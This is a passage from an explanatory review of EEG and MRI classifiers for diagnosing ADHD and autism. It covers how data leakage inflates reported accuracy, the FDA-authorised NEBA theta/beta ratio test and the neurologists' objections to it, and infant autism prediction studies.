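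Overall, accuracy was highest on the raw, uncleaned recordings. With one set of three electrodes, the best accuracy fell from 88% to 78% when the researchers repaired the abnormal bursts. They conclude that uncleaned recordings give "artificially high accuracy", possibly because the classifier detects the restlessness of children with ADHD. Cleaning can also remove some brain signal, which might explain part of the drop. The researchers list 17 earlier studies of these recordings, five of which did no cleaning.

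The researchers' own best result on cleaned recordings, 86.1%, is probably too high for other reasons. They tried so many combinations of electrodes, cleaning methods, recording parts and classifiers that their table of results has about 7.5 million rows. If a combination's true accuracy were 70%, luck would raise its score on 121 children to about 86% roughly once in 30,000 tries. Many of the combinations share most of their data, so they are not millions of independent tries, but luck will still have raised the best score considerably. The researchers also appear to have used all 121 diagnoses to select features before cross-validation, which is another form of leakage.

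Some noise may have remained after cleaning. The most useful electrode in the cleaned recordings, P3, was also among those that had picked up the most noise. Accuracy was higher in later parts of the recordings, which García-Ponsoda and colleagues attribute to children with ADHD losing focus as the task goes on. These children might also fidget more by then, which could add noise to the recordings.

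### Results when each child stays on one side

Aggul then tested neural networks with no child's data in both the training and test sets, combining the results from each child's segments into one answer. Three other studies report separating people in this way: *Benchmarking EEG feature families for ADHD research in children and adolescents* (Sanchis, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026); *Electroencephalogram (EEG) Based Prediction of Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025); and *ADHDeepNet From Raw EEG to Diagnosis* (2025).

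| Study | People with and without ADHD | Unit scored | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchis and colleagues | 51 and 72 | Person | 71% |
| Aggul | 61 and 60 | Child | 73% |
| Kim and colleagues | 107 and 61 | 30-second segment | 89% |
| *ADHDeepNet From Raw EEG to Diagnosis* | 61 and 60 | Child | 99% |

The best of the four neural networks that Aggul compared scored 73% and the worst scored 59%, but the differences between the four could easily be due to chance. Shortening the EEG segments from two seconds to one raised the worst network's score to 71%. Aggul fixed the networks' settings in advance, so the test children's data could not influence them, but a network with better settings might score higher.

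The 95% confidence interval for the best network runs from 66% to 80%. Treating the 15,014 segments as independent would give a margin of error of only 0.7 percentage points. But segments from the same child provide little information about other children, so the margin should be based on the 121 children, which makes it about 8 points.

Sanchis and colleagues used a different set of EEG recordings, made while people aged 6 to 18 played two games that required attention. For each of four recording conditions, they compared 216 combinations of features, segment lengths and classifiers, tuning the settings of each only on people outside the test group. The best AUC was 0.773, in a game where players picked out robots with particular features, and results were weaker in the other game. The 95% interval, from 0.692 to 0.854, is not adjusted for choosing the best of many results.

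The classifier behind that AUC had a sensitivity of 55.6% and a specificity of 86.1%, which give likelihood ratios of 4.0 for a positive result and 0.52 for a negative one. For a child with a 50% chance of having ADHD before the test, a positive result would raise that chance to 80% and a negative result would lower it to 34%. The classifier was more informative than the winning scan-based entry in ADHD-200, but it still missed 44% of the people with ADHD.

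One measurement, the similarity between beta waves at two neighbouring electrodes on the right side of the forehead, contributed consistently to the predictions. Tense forehead muscles also produce signals at these frequencies, so a follow-up study should measure muscle activity separately.

### The Korean study's 91% accuracy

Kim and colleagues recorded EEG from 168 children at three South Korean hospitals while the children sat with their eyes closed. They used machine learning partly because the theta/beta ratio, an older EEG marker of ADHD, gives many false positives. They trained the classifier on 167 children and tested it on the remaining child, repeating this for every child. Its accuracy was 90.81%, which segment leakage cannot explain because no child's EEG was in both the training and test data.

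However, the 91% is the share of EEG segments that the classifier got right, not the share of children. The reported sensitivity of 94.37% and specificity of 82.64% match 2,297 of the 2,434 segments from children with ADHD and 876 of the 1,060 from controls, but they don't correspond to whole numbers of children in groups of 107 and 61. Children with longer recordings therefore counted for more, and the accuracy per child could be higher or lower.

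Differences between the groups could also have raised the classifier's accuracy. The hospitals used four different EEG systems, and the paper does not report how many children from each group used each system, so a site effect is possible. Of the 107 children with ADHD, 81 were taking medication. The ADHD group was also a year younger than the controls on average, and brain rhythms change with age. A rule that ranked younger children as more likely to have ADHD would have an AUC of about 0.65 if ages in each group follow a bell curve.

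The researchers tuned the classifier's settings to get the best score and do not mention setting aside separate children for the tuning. Their result is still stronger evidence than a higher score from a random split. Testing the finished classifier on unmedicated children at a fourth hospital would show how much of its accuracy remains.

### A score of 99% on the same 121 children

*ADHDeepNet From Raw EEG to Diagnosis* is harder to reconcile with the other results. It reports 99.17% accuracy on the Tehran recordings in ten-fold cross-validation across children. It combines the classifications of each child's four-second segments into a single classification, and 99.17% matches 120 of 121 children classified correctly.

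Combining a child's segments into one diagnosis would not prevent leakage by itself. If a classifier had trained on some of a child's segments and classified 95% of the others correctly, a vote among a dozen of those others would nearly always give the right diagnosis. But if no child's segments were in both the training and test data, as the researchers report, they avoided this problem.

The gap between 99% and 73% on the same children is too large to be due to chance. The network may be much better than the ones Aggul tried, or the test children may have influenced the result in some other way, such as through the choice of settings. As with the unusually high ABIDE result, an independent team needs to rerun the method, ideally also on children from another clinic.

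### What an inflated score would mean for a clinician

Taher and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use their classifier as an objective aid to diagnosis. With its reported sensitivity of 97.7% and specificity of 93.2%, a positive result would raise a child's chance of having ADHD from 50% to 93%. If its sensitivity and specificity on new children were both 73%, in line with the best network in Aggul's test, the chance would rise only to 73%, and a clinician who relied on the published figures would overestimate it by about 20 percentage points.

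The difference would be greater in screening. If 5% of children have ADHD, 43% of those flagged would have it based on the published figures, but only 12% would at 73% sensitivity and specificity. At that lower accuracy, a school would send seven children without ADHD for assessment for every child with it.

### EEG classifiers for autism

EEG also appears to do well for autism. A review of 344 autism studies found that EEG had the highest pooled AUC of the methods compared, 0.85 to 0.93, but called the literature rife with bias. By comparison, three of the MRI tests on unseen ABIDE sites gave AUCs of 0.65 to 0.72.

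EEG might carry more information about autism than functional MRI, since it records millisecond changes in brain activity that functional MRI is too slow to follow. But EEG studies also have more opportunities for leakage. An ABIDE classifier usually gets one set of correlations per person, while an EEG classifier may get hundreds of segments. In the survey by Brookshire and colleagues, the only paper that covered autism had split its data by segment. One paper is weak evidence about the whole field, but pooling studies would not remove any inflation in their reported accuracy, just as it does not for MRI.

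A fair comparison of EEG and MRI would record both from the same people and test both classifiers on the same individuals, who were held out of training. It would also measure movement, which can affect both. Even if EEG is no more accurate, it is more practical for young children, including infants too young to show clear signs of autism.

### Foundation models

Some researchers hope that foundation models will make better use of small clinical datasets. An EEG foundation model is a large neural network that is first trained on a large and varied collection of recordings, sometimes more than 10,000 hours. It can then convert a new recording into a short list of numbers, and a much simpler classifier learns to predict the diagnosis from those numbers. The approach is promising for ADHD and autism because researchers have far more EEG recordings overall than recordings of carefully diagnosed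 children.

Foundation models do not solve the leakage problem. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* tested a recent foundation model, REVE, on three sets of recordings from people with and without schizophrenia. The researchers used REVE to summarise five-second segments and trained a simple linear classifier on the summaries. Leakage inflated the results on all three datasets, by an average of 22.53%. A detailed summary of a person's EEG is also likely to contain features that identify that person, which may explain the inflation.

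Foundation models could also introduce another kind of overlap, because their training data may include public recordings that other researchers later use for testing. The effect is probably smaller if the model never saw the diagnoses, but it could still summarise those recordings better than a new patient's. Researchers who test a foundation model on the Tehran children's recordings should therefore check that its original training data did not include them.

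## The theta/beta ratio test allowed in the US as an aid to ADHD diagnosis

One EEG test for ADHD has reached US clinics, and it is much simpler than the classifiers trained on the Tehran recordings. In July 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Neuropsychiatric EEG-Based Assessment Aid (NEBA), made by NEBA Health of Augusta, Georgia. MPR News' *FDA clears brain scan to diagnose ADHD in children* (2013) called it the first medical scan that could help diagnose the condition. The headline overstated the decision, because the FDA allowed the test only as an addition to a clinician's evaluation.

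NEBA calculates a single number from a child's EEG, the ratio of theta to beta activity, and compares it with fixed cutoffs. It does not learn from examples, so it is far less prone to overfitting than a neural network. Doctors could order the test and families could pay for it, so regulators, neurologists and insurers had to judge whether a brain measure belonged in an ordinary ADHD assessment.

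### One number from one electrode

Researchers associate strong activity in slow theta waves with drowsiness and weak activity in faster beta waves with poor concentration. Early studies found more theta and less beta activity in children with ADHD, so the theta/beta ratio looked like a promising marker.

Snyder, Rugino and colleagues (2015), in *Integration of an EEG biomarker with a clinician's ADHD evaluation*, describe how NEBA measures it. A technician places one recording electrode on the crown of the head, at a position called Cz, and uses electrodes at the ears as a reference. The child sits in a straight-backed chair and looks at a point on the wall for ten minutes. Technicians at a central office then discard stretches with blinks or movement, and at least 30 seconds of clean signal must remain. Software works out how much of the signal's power falls in each frequency band and divides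 one by the other:

theta/beta ratio = power in the theta band ÷ power in the beta band

The clinician receives a report that classes the ratio as low, moderate or high. The ratio falls steeply as children grow up, so NEBA has separate cutoffs for ages 6 to 11 and 12 to 17. Snyder and colleagues estimated average ratios by fitting straight lines to their data. For ten-year-olds, the average was about 5.9 in those whose ADHD an expert team confirmed and about 3.7 in those whose diagnosis the team doubted. For 16-year-olds, the averages were about 3.8 and 2.6.

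The ratio is fairly stable from one recording to the next. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *NEBA SYSTEM* (2013), covers 198 young people recorded twice, about two and a half weeks apart. The agreement between their two ratios was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. For ratios between 4.5 and 7.5, the typical measurement error was about 1, so a child whose usual ratio is 6 might easily score 5 or 7 on a given day. NEBA's moderate range is partly meant to catch such borderline results.

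### What the FDA allowed

In its order of July 15, 2013, the FDA permits NEBA for patients aged 6 to 17. A clinician may use it to support a diagnosis after completing an evaluation, or to support a decision to do more tests. The FDA states that the device is "NOT to be used as a stand-alone". The clinician must have experience diagnosing ADHD. NEBA is unsuitable for anyone with a history of seizures or an abnormal EEG, anyone taking anticonvulsants, and anyone who can't keep still for 30 seconds.

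To get a report, the clinic has to send NEBA Health the clinician's conclusion along with the EEG. The report depends on both.

| Clinician's conclusion | Low ratio | Moderate ratio | High ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | Strongly recommends tests for other conditions | Suggests tests for other conditions | Supports the ADHD diagnosis |
| Uncertain | Strongly recommends tests for other conditions | Suggests tests for other conditions | Suggests further tests for ADHD |
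| Not ADHD | No report | No report | No report |

If a clinician concludes that a child has ADHD but the ratio comes back low, the report recommends looking for another cause, such as poor hearing or the after-effects of a head injury. The clinician still makes the final decision. A NEBA result can't be used to reverse a clinician's decision to rule out ADHD. Because the test is done only after a full evaluation, it doesn't shorten the wait for one.

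### The study behind the authorisation

Snyder and colleagues tested this scheme at 13 US clinics. Between December 2007 and June 2008, the clinics recruited 364 children and teenagers with attention or behaviour problems. The analysis covers 275 of them. A clinician at each site evaluated them with interviews, rating scales, IQ tests and a physical examination, while a separate group recorded their EEGs.

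A psychologist, a psychiatrist and a developmental paediatrician who worked together at a Chicago clinic set the reference standard. They read each patient's file without seeing the EEG or the site clinician's diagnosis, then agreed on their own diagnosis. They paid particular attention to criterion E, the diagnostic manual's rule that another condition must not explain the symptoms better.

The site clinicians diagnosed ADHD in 209 of the 275 patients. The Chicago team doubted 93 of those diagnoses, or 44%. The paper reports possible overdiagnosis as 34% because it counts the 93 as a share of all 275 patients. The theta/beta ratio matched the team's conclusion in most cases.

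| Patients whom a clinician diagnosed with ADHD | Team confirmed ADHD | Team doubted ADHD |
|---|---|---|
| High ratio | 95 | 8 |
| Low or moderate ratio | 21 | 85 |
| All | 116 | 93 |

A high theta/beta ratio has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, and a lower one has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. Before the EEG, there was a 56% chance that the team would confirm a clinician's diagnosis. A high theta/beta ratio raised that chance to 92%, and a lower one reduced it to 20%. The theta/beta ratio also matched the team's conclusion for 35 of the 36 patients the clinicians were unsure about.

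These results are much stronger than those from the ADHD-200 scans, even though the test was harder in some ways. Everyone in the study had gone to a clinic with a problem, so NEBA had to distinguish ADHD from conditions that resemble it, whereas most classifiers only have to distinguish people with ADHD from healthy people. The researchers had also set the cutoffs beforehand, using data from patients in an earlier study.

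The patients' medical histories give the ratio some further support. Among patients whose ADHD diagnosis was either confirmed or uncertain, 22% of those with a lower ratio had a medical or neurological condition that can mimic ADHD, compared with 4% of those with a high ratio. The shares were 51% and 24% for a broader list of possible complications, which included medication problems, bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress. But about half of the patients with a lower ratio had nothing on the list, and further tests might not have found anything either.

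### How accuracy rose from 61% to 88%

According to Snyder and colleagues, combining the EEG with the clinician's evaluation could improve diagnostic accuracy from 61% to 88%. The clinicians recorded their diagnoses without seeing the EEG results, so the study did not measure whether seeing them improves accuracy. The researchers calculated the 88% afterwards by assuming that every clinician followed the decision table every time.

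For the clinicians alone, 168 of 275 answers (61%) count as correct: 116 confirmed diagnoses of ADHD, 27 correct decisions that a patient did not have it, and 25 uncertain cases that the team also doubted. The researchers point out that treating "uncertain" as "no" is an assumption. It makes little difference, since leaving out the uncertain cases gives 60% for the clinicians and 87% for the combination.

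A bigger problem is that NEBA's result was counted as correct when it indicated more tests for the 85 patients with a lower ratio whose diagnosis the team doubted. Nobody carried out those tests to find out whether these patients had something else, and they may well have had ADHD too. Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that such patients may still need treatment for their ADHD symptoms.

In a real clinic, some clinicians would ignore a result that contradicted their diagnosis. Others might follow it too readily, a tendency called automation bias that researchers have studied in experiments. To test NEBA directly, researchers would give the report to only half the clinicians and compare the two groups' final diagnoses, preferably after a year or two of follow-up. The 2015 study did not do this, so it can't show that NEBA changes diagnoses or benefits patients.

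### An unusual reference standard

The ratio did far worse when the researchers compared it with the site clinicians' diagnoses. It averaged 4.98 in patients the clinicians diagnosed with ADHD and 4.12 in those they judged not to have it, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations, which chance could explain. The difference was 1.53 standard deviations between patients whose ADHD the team supported and those whose ADHD it doubted. If the ratios follow a bell curve, these differences correspond to AUCs of about 0.61 and 0.86.

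Snyder and colleagues argue that the team's diagnoses were better. In their view, clinicians diagnose ADHD too freely, which mixes patients who have ADHD with patients who don't and hides a real difference in the EEG.

The neurologists Nuwer and Buchhalter, with Shepard (2016), object in *Quantitative EEG in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* that a patient with a main diagnosis of anxiety and a secondary diagnosis of ADHD was counted as not having ADHD, although most clinicians would say the patient has both. This is a serious criticism, because many people with ADHD have another condition. NEBA may partly separate ADHD on its own from ADHD with complications, which is a different task from deciding who has ADHD.

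Two of their other objections are weaker. They fault the study for having no healthy controls, but a clinic does not need a test to tell its patients from healthy children. They also say a cutoff 1.5 standard deviations above the average would wrongly flag 15% of the normal population. On a bell curve it would flag about 7%, and Snyder and colleagues describe setting their cutoffs differently.

The close agreement between the ratio and the team is still hard to dismiss, since each result was reached without knowledge of the other. But all the expert diagnoses came from three people at one clinic that specialises in attention problems and the conditions that resemble them. Another team might have doubted far fewer than 93 of the diagnoses, and the ratio might have agreed less closely with its judgement.

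### Company ties, secret cutoffs and missing recordings

Snyder, the paper's first author, worked in NEBA Health's research department. The company funded the study with help from a federal grant and holds the paper's copyright. The other three authors worked at universities and hospitals, though Nuwer and colleagues describe the authors as involved in commercialising the product. To guard against bias, outside agencies locked the EEG results and both sets of diagnoses in databases before anyone compared them. Snyder and colleagues say that regulators repeated the analyses and got the same results.

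Such checks can catch altered data or arithmetic mistakes, but they can't show whether the test would work as well with another expert team and other patients. Independent researchers would have to repeat the study to find out, and NEBA Health has made this difficult by keeping the cutoffs secret, which it has permission to do. Outsiders can calculate a theta/beta ratio from their own recordings, but they can't tell whether it would count as high under NEBA's cutoffs.

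Snyder and colleagues report that in the earlier study, the cutoffs placed 75% of patients with a clinician's diagnosis of ADHD in the high range, 6% in the moderate range and 19% in the low range. Of those whose symptoms had another explanation, 13% were high, 11% moderate and 76% low. The company set the moderate range to limit false positives and relied on clinicians to identify patients with ADHD.

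The analysis also leaves out 67 people who lacked a complete EEG. In 35 cases the equipment was faulty, which probably has little to do with ADHD. The other 32 people did not produce 30 seconds of clean signal, mostly because they moved too much, so the test gave no result for about one in ten of the people whose equipment worked. These 32 were younger than the rest, at 8.6 years on average compared with 10.1, and had more severe symptoms.

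Some of the 32 had a little usable signal. When the researchers added 29 of them to the analysis, accuracy fell from 88% to 86%, which they describe as a minimal effect. But for overall accuracy to fall that much, the method must have been right about only 18 to 20 of the 29, or roughly two-thirds. The FDA requires patients to keep still for 30 seconds, which at least prevents NEBA from giving results for such children.

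### The neurologists' advice

In October 2016 the American Academy of Neurology advised against using the ratio outside research. In its *Summary of Practice Advisory for Clinicians* (2016), the Academy said doctors should tell families that the ratio "should not be used to confirm an ADHD diagnosis or to support further testing", the two uses the FDA had allowed. The Academy reaffirmed the advice on October 22, 2022, according to the web page for its *Practice Advisory* (2016).

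The first of the Academy's two questions was whether adding the ratio to a clinical examination makes a diagnosis more certain than the examination alone. The Academy found one relevant study, which it placed in the third of its four classes of evidence, and concluded that the answer is unknown. Snyder and colleagues, however, say their study met the Academy's standards for the top class.

The second question was how accurately EEG identifies ADHD when the diagnosis is uncertain. The Academy relied on two top-class studies, published in 2007 and 2008 and both co-written by Snyder, in which the test misidentified 19 of 185 participants, or about 10%. The Academy judged any false-positive rate above 5% unacceptable and warned of significant harm to patients wrongly diagnosed with ADHD.

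The 5% limit came from an estimate of how often US doctors make errors. That is an odd standard for this test, because an error rate across all patients differs from a false-positive rate, which counts only people without the condition. Few of the classifiers in the ADHD literature would meet the limit on new patients, and ordinary diagnosis might not either. By the Chicago team's standard, the clinicians in the 2015 study wrongly diagnosed ADHD in 93 of 145 patients (64%). Combining their assessments with NEBA left 9 wrong diagnoses among the 145 (6%).

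The Academy also pointed out that drowsiness, medication and many neurological disorders increase theta activity. A tired child could therefore have a high ratio for reasons unrelated to ADHD, and the two studies had not checked for lack of sleep. The Academy added that a person's values may change within minutes. The repeat recordings that the FDA reviewed suggest this variation is less of a problem than it sounds, at least when technicians follow a standard procedure.

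### Why the FDA and the neurologists disagreed

The FDA and the Academy gave most weight to different studies. The FDA relied on the results from 275 patients, for whom EEG was a second step after a clinician's evaluation. The Academy's accuracy figure came from the earlier studies, which tested whether EEG could identify ADHD.

The FDA and the Academy also had different decisions to make. The FDA had to decide whether a company could sell the device, and concluded that its probable benefits outweighed its probable risks. Recording an EEG is harmless, NEBA can't override a clinician's judgment that a patient doesn't have ADHD, and no other physiological aid to diagnosing ADHD was legally on the market. The agency reasoned that the test "may reduce the potential for over-diagnosis of ADHD" and so spare some children unnecessary medication. The Academy had to advise doctors on caring for patients,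 and it wanted evidence that the test made diagnoses more certain.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the Chicago team was right about which patients had ADHD. If it was, NEBA would prompt 85 useful second looks and 21 unnecessary ones among the 209 patients with a clinician's diagnosis. Eight patients would be falsely reassured, but their diagnoses were already doubtful without NEBA. Most families would probably accept that trade-off. If the team's doubts had little to do with whether patients really had ADHD, NEBA would needlessly send about half of these patients for more tests, and a high ratio would make clinicians more confident than they should be.

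On the evidence available in 2016, it was reasonable for the FDA to allow a low-risk device and for the Academy to tell doctors not to rely on it. Later research on the ratio has strengthened the Academy's case.

### Later studies of the ratio

The first large studies of the ratio reported a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 98%. According to Nuwer and colleagues, later attempts to reproduce such results found a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 58%, which reduces the likelihood ratio of a positive result from 43 to 1.5. The early studies had about five times as many people with ADHD as controls and left out anyone who had both ADHD and another condition, such as anxiety.

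The measured difference in theta/beta ratio between people with and without ADHD shrank as more studies appeared. Snyder and colleagues plotted the results of six studies against the share of US children diagnosed with ADHD and found that the difference was smaller when diagnoses were more common. They think this happened because clinicians had begun to apply the criteria more loosely. However, any two things that change steadily over the same years will look related, and six points can't rule out other explanations. Early studies often overestimate differences, and later ones may have been more careful.

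Vincent Monastra, who led the early studies, later co-wrote *Different Spectral Analysis Methods for the Theta/Beta Ratio Calculate Different Ratios* (van Dijk, deBeus and colleagues, 2020), which compared several ways of processing the same recordings. The methods gave different ratios, and none separated people with ADHD from controls.

The most thorough test so far is *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis* (2026). The researchers listed the reasonable choices for such a study, such as which electrodes to use, whether participants have their eyes open, and whether to include people on medication. They then ran all 576 combinations on recordings from a large US project, with 894 people with ADHD and 228 controls left after exclusions. For the inattentive type of ADHD, no combination showed a significant overall difference in the ratio.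 For the combined type, 11 did, fewer than the roughly 29 expected by chance. Results were similar in a second group of 381 people.

The study also offers an explanation for the earlier findings. Besides waves, an EEG contains a background signal that is strongest at low frequencies and fades at higher ones. A simple approximation is:

background power at frequency f = constant ÷ fᵏ

Here k describes how steeply the background fades. Even with no theta or beta waves, the ratio of power at 6 cycles a second (theta) to power at 20 (beta) would be (20 ÷ 6)ᵏ, which is 3.3 if k is 1 and 6.1 if k is 1.5. The gap between these made-up values is about as large as the gap between the Chicago team's two groups, so a high ratio may not reflect theta waves at all. Movement can make the background steeper, so the ratio may partly detect restlessness, as may some classifiers trained on the Tehran recordings.

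The 2026 study makes the explanation offered by Snyder and colleagues harder to accept. Even if loose diagnosis reduced the difference to 0.38 standard deviations, as in their own data, a study this large should usually have detected it. It doesn't directly refute the 2015 study, however, because it compared people with ADHD with healthy controls, not with patients who had similar symptoms.

A few later studies do favour the ratio. Halawa, El Sayed and colleagues (2017), in *Frontal theta/beta ratio changes during TOVA in Egyptian ADHD children*, found a significant difference between 52 children with ADHD and 52 healthy controls. During an attention test, the ratio rose in the children with ADHD and fell in the controls. A recording made during a task might therefore be more informative than one made at rest, but NEBA does not record during a task. A high ratio also may not be specific to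 ADHD. The review *EEG Frequency Bands in Psychiatric Disorders* found increased theta or reduced beta activity in several other conditions, including schizophrenia and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

### Insurers and sales

Insurers mostly agreed with the neurologists. Nuwer and colleagues list the policies of four US insurers in 2016, all of which classed this kind of EEG analysis as experimental or investigational for attention disorders. Cigna's policy included NEBA and hair analysis among the tests it would not cover.

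Insurers continue to review the technology. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas (2025) still described NEBA in a December 2025 policy, and BlueChoice HealthPlan has widened the scope of its *Quantitative Electroencephalography as a Diagnostic Aid for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* to include autism and cognitive impairment.

It is unclear whether NEBA Health still sells the ADHD test. The company was active in March 2023, when the FDA cleared its new wireless EEG headset (Innolitics, 2023). That headset only records brain activity for a trained professional to review, and it is not cleared for diagnosis. The FDA's rules for tests like NEBA remain in force, so another company could apply to sell a similar one.

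Some clinics claim far more for the test than the FDA allowed. The Kingsley Clinic calls NEBA "a highly dependable tool for confirming ADHD when results are positive", says a negative result is strong reassurance that a patient doesn't have ADHD, and recommends the test particularly for primary care. Under the FDA's order, only clinicians with experience of diagnosing ADHD should use NEBA, and they should respond to a lower ratio with more tests rather than rule ADHD out. The clinic also wrongly gives the positive predictive value as about 89%. The FDA's summary gives 81% for adolescents and 96% for younger children. Even those values describe the clinician and the EEG together, so a family can't apply them to the EEG alone.

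Other clinics sell broader EEG analyses, often called "brain maps", which compare many measurements from a person's EEG with a database of other people's. Sadar Psych, for example, offers an "Expanded Brain Map" and lists ADHD and autism among the conditions it helps with. A psychologist goes through the results, and the clinic promises to show clients what their brain is doing and why. The FDA's decision on NEBA doesn't support such claims, because it covers only one ratio at one electrode, interpreted alongside a clinical evaluation.

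A brain map will also show something unusual in almost anyone. Suppose a map covers five frequency bands at each of 19 electrodes, for a total of 95 measurements, and marks any measurement more than two standard deviations from the average. If the measurements are normally distributed, a typical healthy child will have about four marked results. A parent who already suspects ADHD or autism could easily take them as the explanation for the child's behavior.

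## Predicting autism from infants' brain scans and EEG

NEBA is for children whom a clinician has already evaluated. In babies, a brain measure could be taken before anyone can diagnose autism from behaviour. Girault (2025) reports in *The developing visual system* that signs of autism usually emerge late in the first year and during the second, but the median age at diagnosis in the United States is about four. The Infant Brain Imaging Study (IBIS), a network of US and Canadian universities, scans babies and follows them to see which ones are diagnosed with autism. In 2017 its researchers reported two classifiers with accuracies of 94% and 97%, far higher than most MRI classifiers achieve in older people at sites not used in training.

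### Why the babies have autistic siblings

IBIS mainly recruits babies with an older autistic sibling, because about one in five of them meet the criteria for autism by age three. This makes them more cost-effective to study than babies in general (Pruett, Todorov and colleagues, 2025, *Brain functional connectivity correlates of autism diagnosis and familial liability in 24-month-olds*). To include 34 autistic children, as the larger of the two 2017 analyses did, researchers need usable scans from about 170 of these younger siblings. In a population where 1 child in 31 is autistic, they would need scans from more than 1,000 babies.

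Autistic children who have an autistic sibling may not represent other autistic children. New mutations are more often the cause when only one child in a family is autistic than when several are. For this reason, Hazlett, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Early brain development in infants at high risk for autism spectrum disorder*, left out three children who met the criteria for autism but had no close autistic relatives. They also excluded babies who were born before 36 weeks or had a genetic syndrome, seizures or hearing loss, among other conditions. Their results don't show how well the classifier would work for an autistic child with no family history of autism, or for a baby with other medical problems.

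### Brain growth at 6 and 12 months

Hazlett and colleagues followed 318 infant siblings of autistic children and a comparison group of 117 babies with no autistic relatives. They scanned the babies during natural sleep at 6, 12 and 24 months. At 24 months, clinicians who had not seen the scan results diagnosed autism in 70 of the siblings.

Only 15 of the diagnosed siblings had usable scans at all three ages. In these 15, the surface of the cortex grew faster between 6 and 12 months than in the other babies, and the whole brain grew faster in the second year. Brain growth in the second year was only weakly related to the severity of autistic behaviour, with a correlation of 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation.

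Total surface area would also be a poor test by itself. At 12 months, the siblings who later received a diagnosis differed from the others by 0.41 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61.

The classifier combined 315 measurements: the baby's sex and, at both ages, the volume inside the skull and the area and thickness of 78 regions of the cortex. A neural network condensed these to 100 numbers, then 10, then 2, which a support vector machine used to classify each baby. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation and retrained the whole network in each round.

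This analysis covered the 179 siblings with measurements at both 6 and 12 months. The classifier flagged 30 of the 34 who later received a diagnosis, for a sensitivity of 88%, and correctly predicted no diagnosis for 138 of the other 145, for a specificity of 95%. Of the 37 babies it flagged, 81% received a diagnosis. The classifier was right for 94% of the babies overall, compared with the 81% that would result from predicting no diagnosis for every baby.

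The margins of error are wide because there were so few autistic babies. The 95% confidence interval is 73% to 95% for sensitivity and 90% to 98% for specificity. These intervals are valid only if the researchers chose the network's design before seeing how well it performed.

The method can't give a result before a baby's first birthday, even though the measurements that contributed most to its predictions came from the six-month scans. The software measured the six-month brain by mapping the surface it had found on the 12-month scan back onto the earlier one, so it needs both scans.

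### A single scan at six months

*Functional neuroimaging of high-risk 6-month-old infants predicts a diagnosis of autism* (Emerson, Adams and colleagues, 2017), by a second IBIS team, made its predictions from a single scan. The team measured functional connectivity in 59 sleeping siblings aged six months, 11 of whom were diagnosed with autism at 24 months. They tested their classifier on each baby after training it on the other 58. It identified 9 of the 11 and produced no false alarms among the other 48.

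The team reports a positive predictive value of 100%, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 62.9%. The interval for sensitivity is 47.8% to 96.8%, so the classifier might miss anywhere from about 3% to about half of autistic siblings. In a second check, the researchers predicted the diagnoses of babies in groups of ten and were right 93% of the time, according to *Neuroimaging technique may help predict autism among high-risk infants* (2017) from NICHD, the US child health institute that helped fund the work. NICHD adds that the researchers want the findings replicated in a larger group.

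### EEG from three months of age

EEG would be easier than MRI to add to a routine baby check. Bosl, Tager-Flusberg and Nelson (2018), in *EEG Analytics for Early Detection of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, recorded 99 siblings of autistic children and 89 low-risk babies at up to seven ages between 3 and 36 months. Each baby sat on a parent's lap while a researcher blew bubbles to hold its attention. The team used 30 seconds of signal from each of 19 electrodes to calculate nine measures of the signal's complexity or predictability in each of six frequency bands, which gave 1,026 features.

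Clinicians later diagnosed autism in 35 of the children, usually at age three. The team trained and tested a separate classifier for each age, leaving out one child at a time.

| Age at EEG | Children | Later diagnosed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 41 | 11 | 82% | 99% | 97% |
| 6 months | 131 | 18 | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 9 months | 154 | 26 | 96% | 90% | 65% |
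| 12 months | 158 | 31 | 87% | 90% | 71% |
| 24 months | 129 | 26 | 96% | 88% | 67% |

The three-month result is doubtful. Only 30 of those babies did not have autism, so a single false positive would lower the specificity from 100% to 97%, making 99% impossible. Oddly, a positive result was also more reliable at six months than at 24 months, when autism is much easier to see.

The choice of training data could explain some of the false alarms. Bosl and colleagues trained each classifier to tell autistic children from low-risk children and left the undiagnosed siblings out of training. Because 32 of the 35 autistic children had an autistic sibling and none of the low-risk children did, a classifier could partly learn to detect family history. At nine months, the classifier wrongly flagged about 13 of the 53 undiagnosed siblings and none of the low-risk babies.

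Pruett and colleagues found a brain difference of this kind using MRI at 24 months. Connections within the default mode network were weaker in siblings than in low-risk toddlers, even among siblings who showed almost no autistic behaviour. But family history can't explain the EEG result at six months, because the classifier flagged only about 1 of 43 undiagnosed siblings.

Leakage through feature selection could also explain high scores. The team used software to pick the most informative of the 1,026 features but does not say that it repeated this step each time it left out a child.

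### Have the results held up in new babies?

In March 2025 Girault, who works at one of the IBIS universities, wrote that no other study had measured cortical growth in siblings over the same ages. Eight years after Hazlett and colleagues published their finding, there was therefore no comparable study to check it against. Girault also pointed out that many of the infant MRI studies used the same group of babies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A study of three-year-old boys offers some indirect support, because those with autism had a larger cortical surface.

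Pruett and colleagues reported an even higher accuracy in July 2025. Their classifier used functional connectivity at 24 months and correctly classified 108 of 109 siblings. They call this result "likely optimistic", since they had more than 26,000 connections per child and only 22 autistic children. They could not get similar accuracy with shuffled diagnoses, so the result is probably not pure chance.

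They then tested the classifier, without further changes, on 26 low-risk toddlers. It correctly classified all of them as non-autistic, but a program that gave every child that label would have done as well. Some of the siblings were also in the six-month study, and at 24 months clinicians can often diagnose autism without a scan. The result is a useful sign that the scans contain information about autism, but it does not replicate the six-month prediction.

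The IBIS researchers are recruiting 250 new siblings for a proper test of the predictions, after delays during the pandemic. In 2025, they expected it to be several years before they could check this group's 24-month results.

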